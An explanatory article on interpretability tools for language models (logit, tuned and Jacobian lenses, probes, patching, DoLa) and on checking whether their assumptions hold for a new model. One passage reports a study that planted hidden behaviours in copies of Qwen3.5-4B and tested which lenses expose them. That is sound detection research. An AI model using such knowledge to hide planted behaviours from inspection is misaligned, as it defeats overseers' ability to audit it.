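# Checking whether an interpretability tool's assumptions hold for a new model

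## What does an interpretability tool take for granted about a model?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that are set automatically during training. Nobody can read these weights the way a programmer reads source code, so researchers have built tools to help. Some turn the activity in the middle of the network into a list of words, some test whether it carries a particular piece of information, and others change it and record what happens to the answer.

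Researchers developed many interpretability tools on small open models such as GPT-2 and later applied them to other models. This is risky because each tool depends on certain facts about the network that may not hold for a different one. When one of them doesn't hold, the software rarely stops with an error. It still returns a list of words or a score, and the user has to find out some other way that the result is no longer meaningful.

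### Inside a transformer

Almost every large language model today is a transformer or a close variant of one. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A typical layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

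Most of what follows depends on how a layer hands on its result. It adds the result to the vector that came in:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector that arrives at layer $l$, and $F_l$ is everything the layer computes. (Attention also uses the vectors at other positions, which the formula leaves out.) Applying the rule from the bottom of the stack to the top gives

$$h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + \dots + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})$$

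so the last vector is the token's starting vector plus one contribution from each layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running total, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. They also pointed out that its individual coordinates have no special standing. If someone rotated the stream, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore little reason to expect the 400th entry of the vector to stand for anything, and researchers look for directions instead, meaning particular mixtures of entries.

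After its final layer, the model multiplies the last vector by a matrix called the unembedding, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Because the last vector is a sum, each score is also a sum. For example, a score of 3.5 for "Paris" might consist of 1 from the starting vector, 3 from layer 20 and −0.5 from layer 25. Splitting a score this way is called direct logit attribution, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as projecting one layer's output straight into the vocabulary.

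Normalisation complicates the sum. A normalisation step rescales a vector to a standard size, which keeps training stable, and designers have put it in different places. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the two classic arrangements:

- pre-norm: $h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$, with one extra normalisation after the last layer
- post-norm: $\mathrm{Norm}(h + F(h))$

The original transformer and the 2018 language model BERT were post-norm, as *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) recounts, but pre-norm has since become the standard. In a pre-norm model, each layer receives a rescaled copy of the residual stream, and the stream itself stays a plain sum of contributions. In a post-norm model, every layer rescales the whole sum, including earlier contributions, so a formula for splitting up a score in pre-norm models gives these contributions the wrong shares. Even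 in a pre-norm model, the final normalisation divides the sum by a factor that varies with the input. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a detail because the rest of the operation folds into neighbouring weights, but anyone splitting up a score still has to hold the factor at its value for that input.

Some newer models fit neither formula. Gemma 2, from Google, normalises both the input and the output of each block. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises only the output before adding it, $h + \mathrm{Norm}(F(h))$, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). In both models, the stream is still a sum. Papers label these designs differently, though. *LayerRoPE* (2026) classes OLMo 2 as post-norm, while *Peri-LN* (2025) groups it with Gemma 2 under a third label, "peri". A model's equation is therefore a safer basis for conclusions about its stream than the label "post-norm".

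### The common tools

A lens turns a middle layer's vector into scores over the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to that vector, as though the model had stopped at that layer. The tuned lens first applies an affine map (a matrix plus an offset), trained separately for each layer to bring the lens's output close to the model's final output. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) first applies the average derivative of the final layer with respect to the middle layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens in 2026, averages this derivative over a thousand prompts and over pairs of token positions, so the lens's top-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

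A model's activations are the numbers it computes while it runs. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from these activations, such as whether a sentence is true. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild activations by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction matches one concept.

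Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. A researcher might run "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Poland is", copy one middle-layer activation from the Poland run into the France run, and see whether the answer moves towards Warsaw. Doing this for every component takes many runs, so attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that activation. Gradient attributions similarly score each input token by how steeply the output depends on it.

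### Architecture, learned representation and procedure

The tools rest on assumptions of three kinds, and each kind needs its own way of checking.

The most common assumption about a model's architecture is that it has a single residual stream to which layers add their outputs. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume this implicitly and do not transfer directly to models with several parallel streams. Few papers state such assumptions, but *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) does. Its method for tracing a prediction back through a model requires an additive stream and requires attention and MLPs to share a common mathematical form. The paper also states that it assumes pre-norm placement. A user can check assumptions like these by reading the model's code, and the answer holds for every checkpoint (saved set of weights) with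 the same architecture.

Assumptions about the learned representation depend on what training produced, so reading the code can't settle them. Steering vectors and probes that fit a straight boundary assume that concepts are linear, meaning that a concept corresponds to a direction, the activation's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction strengthens it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of this hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers only some. They find support for the weak version and substantial counterexamples to the strong one, and treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings. Sparse autoencoders also assume sparsity: a model may store far more concepts than its vectors have entries, as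 long as only a handful are active on any one token.

The logit lens needs shared coordinates, meaning that a direction must represent the same thing in the middle layers as at the unembedding. The additive stream makes this plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Whatever a layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it, but a later layer can remove information from one direction and write it back in another. The tuned lens exists because the logit lens is brittle on some models. The J-lens instead assumes that an average of many derivatives is representative of the individual ones. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) observes that the average need not behave like any of them. In the simplest case, an activation raises a word's score on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the J-lens shows nothing even though the activation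 changes the score on every prompt.

Procedural assumptions concern the experiment itself. The code has to read the tensor (array of numbers) that the researcher intends. OLMo 2, for instance, normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a program that records the raw output gets a different vector from the one the stream receives. Reviewers can miss mistakes in code and execution. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluated the code as well as the text of 30 pieces of interpretability research and found 51 issues that human reviewers had missed. Patching also requires the replacement activation to be a state the model could plausibly reach by itself. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, lists the unnatural states that patching can produce among the problems it only partly solves.

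### Noisy tools and invalid ones

A failed assumption can make a tool noisy or invalid. A noisy tool's output is still relevant to the question but has a large error, while an invalid tool's output is not relevant at all. For example, a bathroom scale that wobbles by a kilogram is a noisy measure of weight, but even a perfectly steady scale is not a valid measure of height.

Noise and invalidity need different remedies. More prompts and repeated runs reduce noise. For this reason, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends treating the search for circuits, the sets of components behind a behaviour, as a statistical estimate, and warns against relying on a single unstable result. Repetition doesn't fix an invalid tool, which may give the same irrelevant answer each time. Exposing an invalid tool takes a control, a case in which the right answer is known or there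 is nothing to find. *LLMs Explain't*, a post-mortem from January 2026, describes two explanation methods that looked plausible under standard evaluation until such controls undermined their premises. Barez and colleagues cite an extreme example in which a sufficiently flexible mapping can match even a network with random weights to an algorithm of the researcher's choosing. A good match of that kind is not evidence of what a trained network computes.

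A tool's validity for a given model also depends on the question being asked. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the statistical term "estimand" for the quantity that would answer that question. A probe's estimand is how well one can decode a property from the activations. Finding out whether the model uses that property requires a different estimand. In their example, activations at some layer accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request, but an earlier layer may be driving both the activations and the refusal. The probe is then valid for measuring how well refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not for determining whether the model uses those activations to refuse.

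The table pairs each tool with one assumption that is likely to cause problems on a new model. Checking that assumption can catch a failure with little effort, but passing the check does not establish that the tool is valid.

| Tool | Assumption | Architecture or training run that would break it | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Middle layers share the output's coordinates | Training that leaves late layers re-encoding the stream | Agreement with the final output, layer by layer |
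| Tuned lens | The fitted affine maps still apply | A later checkpoint with shifted activations | Lens error on the new checkpoint |
| J-lens | The average derivative resembles individual ones | Layers whose effect reverses with context | Comparison with single-prompt derivatives |
| Probe | The property is readable without a powerful classifier | Training that stores it in a tangled form | The same probe on shuffled labels |
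| Steering vector | One direction controls the behaviour | Training that stores the concept on a curve | A random vector of equal length |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations are sparse sums of the dictionary's directions | Fine-tuning that adds or moves directions | Reconstruction error on the new model |
| Direct logit attribution | One additive stream reaches the unembedding | Original post-norm, or parallel streams | Contributions add up to the logit |
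| Gradient attribution | The local slope reflects a real change | Components in a flat, saturated range | Deletion of the top-ranked tokens |
| Activation patching | The replacement is plausible and no backup takes over | Redundant components | A patch from the same run, which should change nothing |
| Attribution patching | The effect grows in a straight line with the change | Strong curvature between the two runs | Exact patching of a few components |

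### An audit of stated assumptions

If papers listed the conditions their methods need, someone with a new model could check each one. In *Position* (May 2026), Lin and Liu checked whether papers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations, list such conditions for their causal claims. They looked for identification assumptions, the conditions under which data settle a causal claim. The term comes from econometrics, where an author who says that a training scheme raised wages must explain why the people who joined would not have earned more anyway.

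Lin and Liu picked ten papers from 2023 and 2024 by judgement rather than at random, covering circuits and patching, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction. Causal abstraction tries to match a network's internal states to the variables of a simpler algorithm. One coder searched the papers' main texts and graded each paper on four points. None of the ten had a section on identification assumptions; six discussed them in part and four did not state them. None ran a test that could have refuted its assumptions, though three included some sensitivity analysis. Two abstracts made explicit causal claims without giving a basis for identification, and the other eight made implicit ones.

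The fourth point was what Lin and Liu call validation metric substitution, which means offering a good score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions under which the score would support it. Five papers did this outright and three in part. The two that distinguished the score from the assumptions were both studies of how interpretability methods fail. In one of them, patching the apparently correct direction changed the model's behaviour as expected, but activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace produced the same change, so the effect did not show that the patched direction was the one the model relies on.

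For each method Lin and Liu spell out what a causal reading requires:

- Activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways; the patch does not wake a dormant parallel pathway; the output measure reflects the property of interest.
- Sparse autoencoders: the dictionary recovers the model's own features and not an arbitrary rotation of them; features do not split into simpler ones; each feature stands for one concept; the dictionary captures every feature that matters causally.
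- Causal abstraction: the match between network and algorithm survives intervention; the search for a match finds real ones and not statistical artefacts.
- Probing with ablation (deleting what the probe finds): the concept sits in single neurons or a small subspace; the deletion removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that concept.

They then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders. Neither coder found a dedicated section in any of them, and between 19 and 26 papers substituted a metric for an assumption, depending on how the coders' disagreements are resolved. The absence of dedicated sections deserves little weight because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, not the main text where such a section would appear. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect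 agreement. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the ten papers whose main text was read, and Lin and Liu decline to estimate from those how common the problem is. Lin and Liu are also imprecise on at least one detail, describing a well-known GPT-2 study as patching 10 attention heads, whereas Chen and colleagues count 26 in its circuit.

They propose a disclosure rule under which papers that make causal claims would say so in the abstract, name their strategy, number their assumptions, test or stress them, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. To the objection that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need a causal theory, they answer that authors who avoid causal language would be exempt. They have a weaker answer to the worry that these sections would become boilerplate, which is that reviewers should learn to tell the difference. Nobody appears to have published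 a reply as of early December 2026.

The lists cover what a causal claim needs once the tool is working. None of them mentions checking whether a new model has a single additive stream, where it places normalisation, or whether its coordinates stay the same from layer to layer. A paper could therefore meet all of Lin and Liu's requirements without establishing whether its method applies to a model with four streams.

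## Can middle layers be read with the model's output vocabulary?

A language model converts only the vector from its last layer into words. Lenses apply the same conversion, with or without a correction, to vectors from earlier layers. For some models and layers, the output lists the model's provisional guesses at the next word. For others, it looks like such a list but is actually the most recent input word, or a set of words that the lens ranks highly on any input.

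### The logit lens

Because the residual stream is a sum, the last vector equals the vector at layer $l$ plus whatever the remaining layers add to it. The model's scores are therefore

$$\mathrm{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding. The logit lens sets all the later updates to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)$$

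Reading layer $l$ with the unembedding assumes that the two share coordinates and that the later layers' updates can reasonably be replaced with zero. It doesn't assume that those layers do nothing, since the difference between the reading and the final output is often what the user wants to study. The second assumption can fail if the later layers add roughly the same vector on every input, because the model can come to rely on that vector as a constant. Leaving it out then gives the unembedding an input unlike any it received in training.

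The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and it worked well on GPT-2. In the 48-layer version, the middle layers' guesses were often wrong but sensible. After "model with 175", for example, the lens showed "million". By the middle layers, the model's eventual top choice usually ranked near the top of the list. But in a text that repeats "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", and the word appeared in the readout only in the very last layers. The model must have carried some information about the word until then, so a word's absence from the readout doesn't mean that the layer lacks the information.

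*interpreting GPT* also points out that a model could rotate the vector at every layer and still perform exactly the same computation, in which case the unembedding would turn its middle layers into nonsense. Nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 might not do this because each layer adds to a stream, which makes it easy to leave most of the vector alone, and because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both are tendencies of training, so the method may not work on another model.

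The logit lens, which reads middle layers with the model's output vocabulary, works poorly on several models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report that by 2021 nostalgebraist had found the lens uninformative on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and had tried to fix it by keeping the last layer in the calculation. This helped only partly. On one sample text, GPT-Neo-2.7B still gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The lens also worked poorly on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of these two models, its top word was often the input token, which the model had just read, rather than a plausible next word. This output reflects something real about those layers, since the token's starting vector is still part of the sum that the lens decodes, but it would be a mistake to read it as a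 prediction.

Newer models can show the same problem. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) applied the logit lens to the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. It almost never found the model's final token before a closing phase, which took up about a fifth of the depth on average across the eight models they studied. An affine lens trained for each layer ranked that token first at about 20% of positions from layer 1 onwards. Both models have the additive streams that the logit lens requires, but their learned coordinates do not meet its requirements.

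### Measuring a lens's bias

Nonsense is easy to notice, but a readable list can mislead too. A lens may put too much probability on certain words at every position, whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging over a large sample of text. Let $p(v)$ be the average probability that the model's final output gives to token $v$, and $q_l(v)$ the average that the lens gives it at layer $l$. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages:

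$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_l) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and $q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$, so that $q$ swaps the probabilities of the most and least likely tokens in $p$. The first token contributes $0.5 \times \log_2 2.5 \approx 0.66$, the second contributes 0, and the third contributes $0.2 \times \log_2 0.4 \approx -0.26$. The KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is the sum, about 0.40 bits.

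Belrose and colleagues found a bias of about 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens gave the tokens the model favours between a sixteenth and a thirty-second of their proper share of the probability, on a geometric average. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size from one family, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

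Bias of this size undermines a popular use of the lens, which is to track a word's probability through the layers as though the model were gathering evidence for it. Belrose and colleagues point out that an onlooker shouldn't be able to predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will move. With a biased lens, the movement is predictable, because words that the lens gives too little probability must become more probable by the last layer, whatever the model is computing.

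This test can reveal a bad lens, but a low bias doesn't show that the lens is good. A lens that ignored the text and returned $p$ at every position would have a bias of zero.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a correction for each of the logit lens's two assumptions:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_l$ translates layer $l$'s coordinates into those of the last layer. Training leaves the model alone and adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise

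$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{final}}\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l))\big)\big]$$

where $P_{\mathrm{final}}$ is the model's own output distribution at the same position. Here the comparison is made position by position, unlike in the bias test, so a lens can't reach a low loss by getting only the averages right. Belrose and colleagues started each map at the identity, which makes it equal to the logit lens, and trained for 250 steps on about 260,000 tokens each. A full set of maps took under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

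On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens consistently predicted text better than the logit lens, and on GPT-Neo-2.7B it removed most of the bias. The choice of lens can also reverse a finding. On Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues measured the correlation between how many layers the model needed before its top answer stopped changing and how late in training it had learned each example. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

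The choice of lens sometimes hardly matters. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when an open model can explain a closed one, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses and found no sign that the switch changed its results, though this was an exploratory run with a single random seed.

Unlike the logit lens, a lens with a trained map has millions of adjustable numbers of its own, so it might supply information that the layer lacks. Belrose and colleagues argue that the map is trained to match the model's output rather than the true next word, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts the model doesn't know. They also tested the lens causally. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions whose removal most disturbed the trained lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model. Directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more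 to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and none mattered only to the lens. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the trained lens's ten most influential directions with values from an unrelated text. The lens's output and the model's output tended to shift in the same way, somewhat more so than with the logit lens.

These results are evidence against the lens relying on features the model doesn't use, but they don't rule out a lens that outputs the model's answer before the model has computed it. Suppose a layer represents "Mars", and later layers turn this into "red". A lens that maps the evidence for Mars directly to "red" has a lower loss than one that outputs "Mars", and it depends on the same directions as the model. It would pass both causal tests and still misrepresent the state of that layer.

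Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported it in their July 2026 paper on the J-lens, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On a prompt with exactly these steps, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens had a different fault in roughly the first third of the model, where its matrix was close to the identity and its whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_l$, which is the same for every input. A lens like that can have a low bias while revealing nothing about the text.

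The maps that Lombardo and colleagues trained must do more than make a constant guess, which would hardly match the model's final choice at a fifth of positions. They may still be doing something simple, because many words are predictable from the previous word alone and a trained map can learn such pairings. The early success shows that one can recover the prediction from layer 1, but not that the model has already made it there.

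### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens replaces the trained map with a measured one. Nudge the stream slightly at layer $l$ and position $t$, and the last layer's vector shifts at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that records how much each entry shifts for each entry nudged. The J-lens averages these matrices and applies the result before the unembedding:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)$$

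When $J_l$ is the identity, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. To see what the matrix corrects in other cases, suppose the stream has two entries, and the unembedding maps the first to "cat" and the second to "dog". If the later layers swap the two entries, a middle-layer vector of $(1, 0)$ will end up as "dog". The logit lens decodes it as "cat" because it leaves out the swap, while the J-lens decodes it as "dog" because the Jacobian is the swap itself.

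A tuned lens would learn the swap too. The two methods give different results when later layers compute something new. The tuned lens predicts what the model usually outputs at the end, given similar activations. The J-lens estimates which words would become more likely, on average over ordinary text, if the activation were slightly stronger. Strengthening the activation for "Mars" mostly makes the word "Mars" more likely, so the J-lens still shows the intermediate step.

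The average hides effects that cancel across prompts, and it also makes some features more visible than others. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* attributes a feature's visibility to the size of its effect and to how consistent that effect is across contexts and across distances between positions. An important feature may therefore be nearly invisible if the model uses it only in rare circumstances. Much of the average may also be noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the large derivatives are concentrated at short distances and at a few positions, and proposes building the lens from those derivatives alone.

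All three lenses also need a concept to have a one-token name. When Claude represented "photosynthesis", which its vocabulary splits into pieces, the J-lens could show only "phot". The concepts a lens can reveal therefore depend partly on the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens and varies between model families.

### Evidence from Claude, Qwen and other models

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to work out a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted how often each lens placed that concept among its top words at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for questions that chain two facts and for word associations, and large for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens came last, and almost never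 recovered the concept on two of the sets.

They also tested whether the J-lens's directions affect the model's answers. In one experiment, they removed the part of an activation that stood for one concept, such as "Soccer", and put in an equal amount of another, such as "Rugby". In Claude models of three sizes, the answer changed to match the new concept more often when they swapped along J-lens directions than when they used the other lenses' directions.

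In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, none of the three lenses gave a meaningful reading. From about 38% to 58% of the depth, the J-lens often revealed concepts that the logit lens missed. After that, the readings from these two lenses became more similar, and in the last few layers all three lenses showed only the next token. Gurnee and colleagues found the logit lens "quite useful in practice", though less reliable in earlier layers.

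The J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at matching the model's next-token distribution, and did worse than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues say this is by design, since they built the lens to show what the model might say at some point, not what it will say next. That's a reasonable position given the swap results. It means that agreement with the final output, the natural test for the other two lenses, can't show whether a replication of the J-lens worked.

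Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Anthropic asked to review the work, replicated part of it with two colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the multilingual and typing-error results held up. Nanda also counts word association as a success despite poor scores, because the team's test accepted only one answer per prompt and related words ranked much higher than others. The poetry and arithmetic replications failed. On questions that chain two facts, replacing the intermediate concept changed the answer, but replacing the answer directly always worked better, so the test could not show that the lens had found a separate intermediate step. Nanda suggests these two-fact questions were too easy, and that experimenter error or a weaker model may explain the outright failures. He accepts the paper's core claims and expects the lens to be better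 at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them.

Results on other models are similarly mixed. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, applied the J-lens to Minerva-7B, an Italian–English model. They tested 25 cases in which the model repeated a falsehood from the prompt although the lens showed the true answer inside the model. Removing the J-lens direction for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 cases, while removing a random direction restored it in none. They also used directions taken straight from the unembedding, so the experiment supports reading the residual stream through the vocabulary more than it supports the Jacobian correction.

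In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted hidden behaviours in copies of Qwen3.5-4B. They used different lenses to decode the difference in weights between each copy and the original, and checked how high each lens ranked a word naming the behaviour. The J-lens gave the word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. But the J-lens is evidently biased too. It pushed the same unrelated words up in many layers, so it rarely improved the word's rank after they combined all the layers.

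A refinement called the J++-lens did better than the logit lens in all 12 settings. It groups similar activations, averages the derivatives within each group, and gives little or negative weight to groups whose readings are incoherent. It needs labelled examples to set those weights, which brings back some of the dependence on training that the J-lens avoided. When Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded differences in activations instead of weights, both refinements gave mixed results.

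More replications should follow, since Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, up to the size of Llama 70B. But a matrix can be fitted for any model that permits the calculation, so having one is not evidence that the readings are right. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that the usual fitting target fails altogether on looped models, which run the same layers several times.

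### The failed replication on GPT-2

The least favourable result for the J-lens comes from GPT-2, the model on which the logit lens was first used. A self-described beginner fitted J-lenses to GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, then checked how highly the J-lens and the logit lens each ranked the token the model would predict next. In the small model, the J-lens ranked that token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. In the medium model, the J-lens ranked it higher at only 1 of 23 layers, by a single place in a vocabulary of about 50,000. In early layers of the small model, the J-lens typically ranked the token thousands of places down, while the logit lens kept it within about the top 43.

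The experimenter first fitted the lens on 30 text sequences, compared with about 1,000 in the original paper. Repeating the work with 150 didn't change the result. The small number of sequences probably doesn't explain the result, because Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts were enough to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5, and Nanda's team used 25. The experimenter's inexperience doesn't seem to explain it either, since the code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity replaced $J_l$, and its derivatives matched direct measurements to within about one part in a million.

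The choice of metric matters more. The J-lens also fails at ranking the next token on Claude, but there it recovers intermediate concepts better than its rivals. Its loss on GPT-2 is therefore what one would expect from the original paper. The J-lens also lost on a second metric, which used the tokens one to five places ahead. This metric is closer to the lens's purpose, but the next few words of a text are mostly not the concepts that a model is reasoning with. The experiment included no prompts with a known intermediate step, and models as small as GPT-2 may handle few such prompts.

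The results suggest a problem with the fit, because they depended heavily on how many positions at the start of each text were left out. These positions often have unusually large activations, and the standard recipe leaves out the first 16. Raising the number left out from 0 to 16 and then to 32 improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937 and then to 408. The rank was still improving at 32, so the best result for GPT-2 is unknown, although even 408 is far behind the logit lens. The experiment shows that the J-lens predicts GPT-2's next words poorly, but it did not test whether the J-lens can read GPT-2's intermediate concepts.

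### DoLa on models its designers had not tried

A lens can also fail as a component of another method. DoLa is a way of generating text that uses the logit lens to make a model more truthful. It takes the final distribution $q_L$ and the logit lens's distribution $q_P$ at whichever earlier layer differs from it most, and scores each sufficiently likely token by

$$\log\frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)}$$

Suppose the final layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.4 and "Canberra" 0.3 as the capital of Australia, and the earlier layer gives them 0.3 and 0.05. Ordinary decoding picks Sydney, but DoLa picks Canberra because its probability grew sixfold between the two layers. The idea is that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so an answer whose probability grows there is more likely to be true.

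The DoLa paper reported results only for the Llama 1 family. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. The table gives scores without and with DoLa. TruthfulQA is a test built around common misconceptions. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model ranks the one correct answer as most likely, and its MC2 score is the share of probability the model puts on correct answers. FACTOR measures how often a model ranks the accurate continuation of a news text as most likely.

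| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.43 → 0.44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 69 → 68 |
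| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 82 → 82 |

Only Llama 1 gained on all three measures. Pythia gained on TruthfulQA and lost on FACTOR, most of the other models barely changed, and Qwen 2 72B did clearly worse on TruthfulQA. These results use the best of several settings for each model, chosen by MC1 on TruthfulQA and by accuracy on FACTOR, so the comparison, if anything, favors DoLa. Part of the original gain also came from a calculation error. The designers had left out a final softmax, and restoring it lowered Llama 1's MC2 score with DoLa from 0.64 to 0.52.

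Da Silva and colleagues blame DoLa's assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually. Under the logit lens, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so an earlier layer offered no useful contrast. The sudden rise could also come from the lens itself. On Qwen2.5, the successor of one of these families, the logit lens recovers almost nothing until the final phase, and a similar jump would appear wherever the lens started to work. Repeating the plot with a tuned lens would help separate the two explanations. Either way, DoLa depends on a pattern that its designers had seen in one family and that most of the others don't share.

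### Checks before using a lens on a new model

The quickest check is to measure the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final output, average it over ordinary text, and plot it by layer. For the logit lens, the divergence at the last layer must be exactly zero, and any other value means there is an error in the code. If the divergence stays high until near the last layer, as the results on Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 suggest it will, the logit lens isn't showing the model's predictions in the layers before the drop. The same plot works for the tuned lens, as long as the lens wasn't trained on the text used for the check.

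The plot is not very informative for the J-lens, so the lens has to be tested on questions with known intermediate steps instead. Neuronpedia uses the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The intermediate step is "spider", and a working J-lens should rank it highly at some middle layer. The model must be able to answer the questions correctly without writing out its reasoning, or the intermediate step may not be there. A new implementation also needs to be checked against a trusted one. *Silent Dissent* (2026) did this before fitting a lens to a Gemma model, and matched the reference code to within $10^{-8}$.

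The bias test needs no extra runs of the model, since it uses the same outputs, averaged over positions before the comparison. It is most useful for tracking a word's probability from layer to layer, because if the bias changes between two layers, part of any change in the probability comes from the lens. A J-lens isn't meant to match the next-token distribution, so a more direct version of the test is to list the words that appear near the top in many layers on unrelated texts, and to discount them.

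The share of input-token readouts is the fraction of positions where the lens's top word is the token the model has just read. The right baseline is the same share for the model's final output, because some texts repeat words. A much higher share in the middle layers means the lens is recovering the input there, as it did on BLOOM and OPT-125M. Prompts that contain the concept under study are then a poor choice, because the word could appear in the readout even if the model has done nothing with it.

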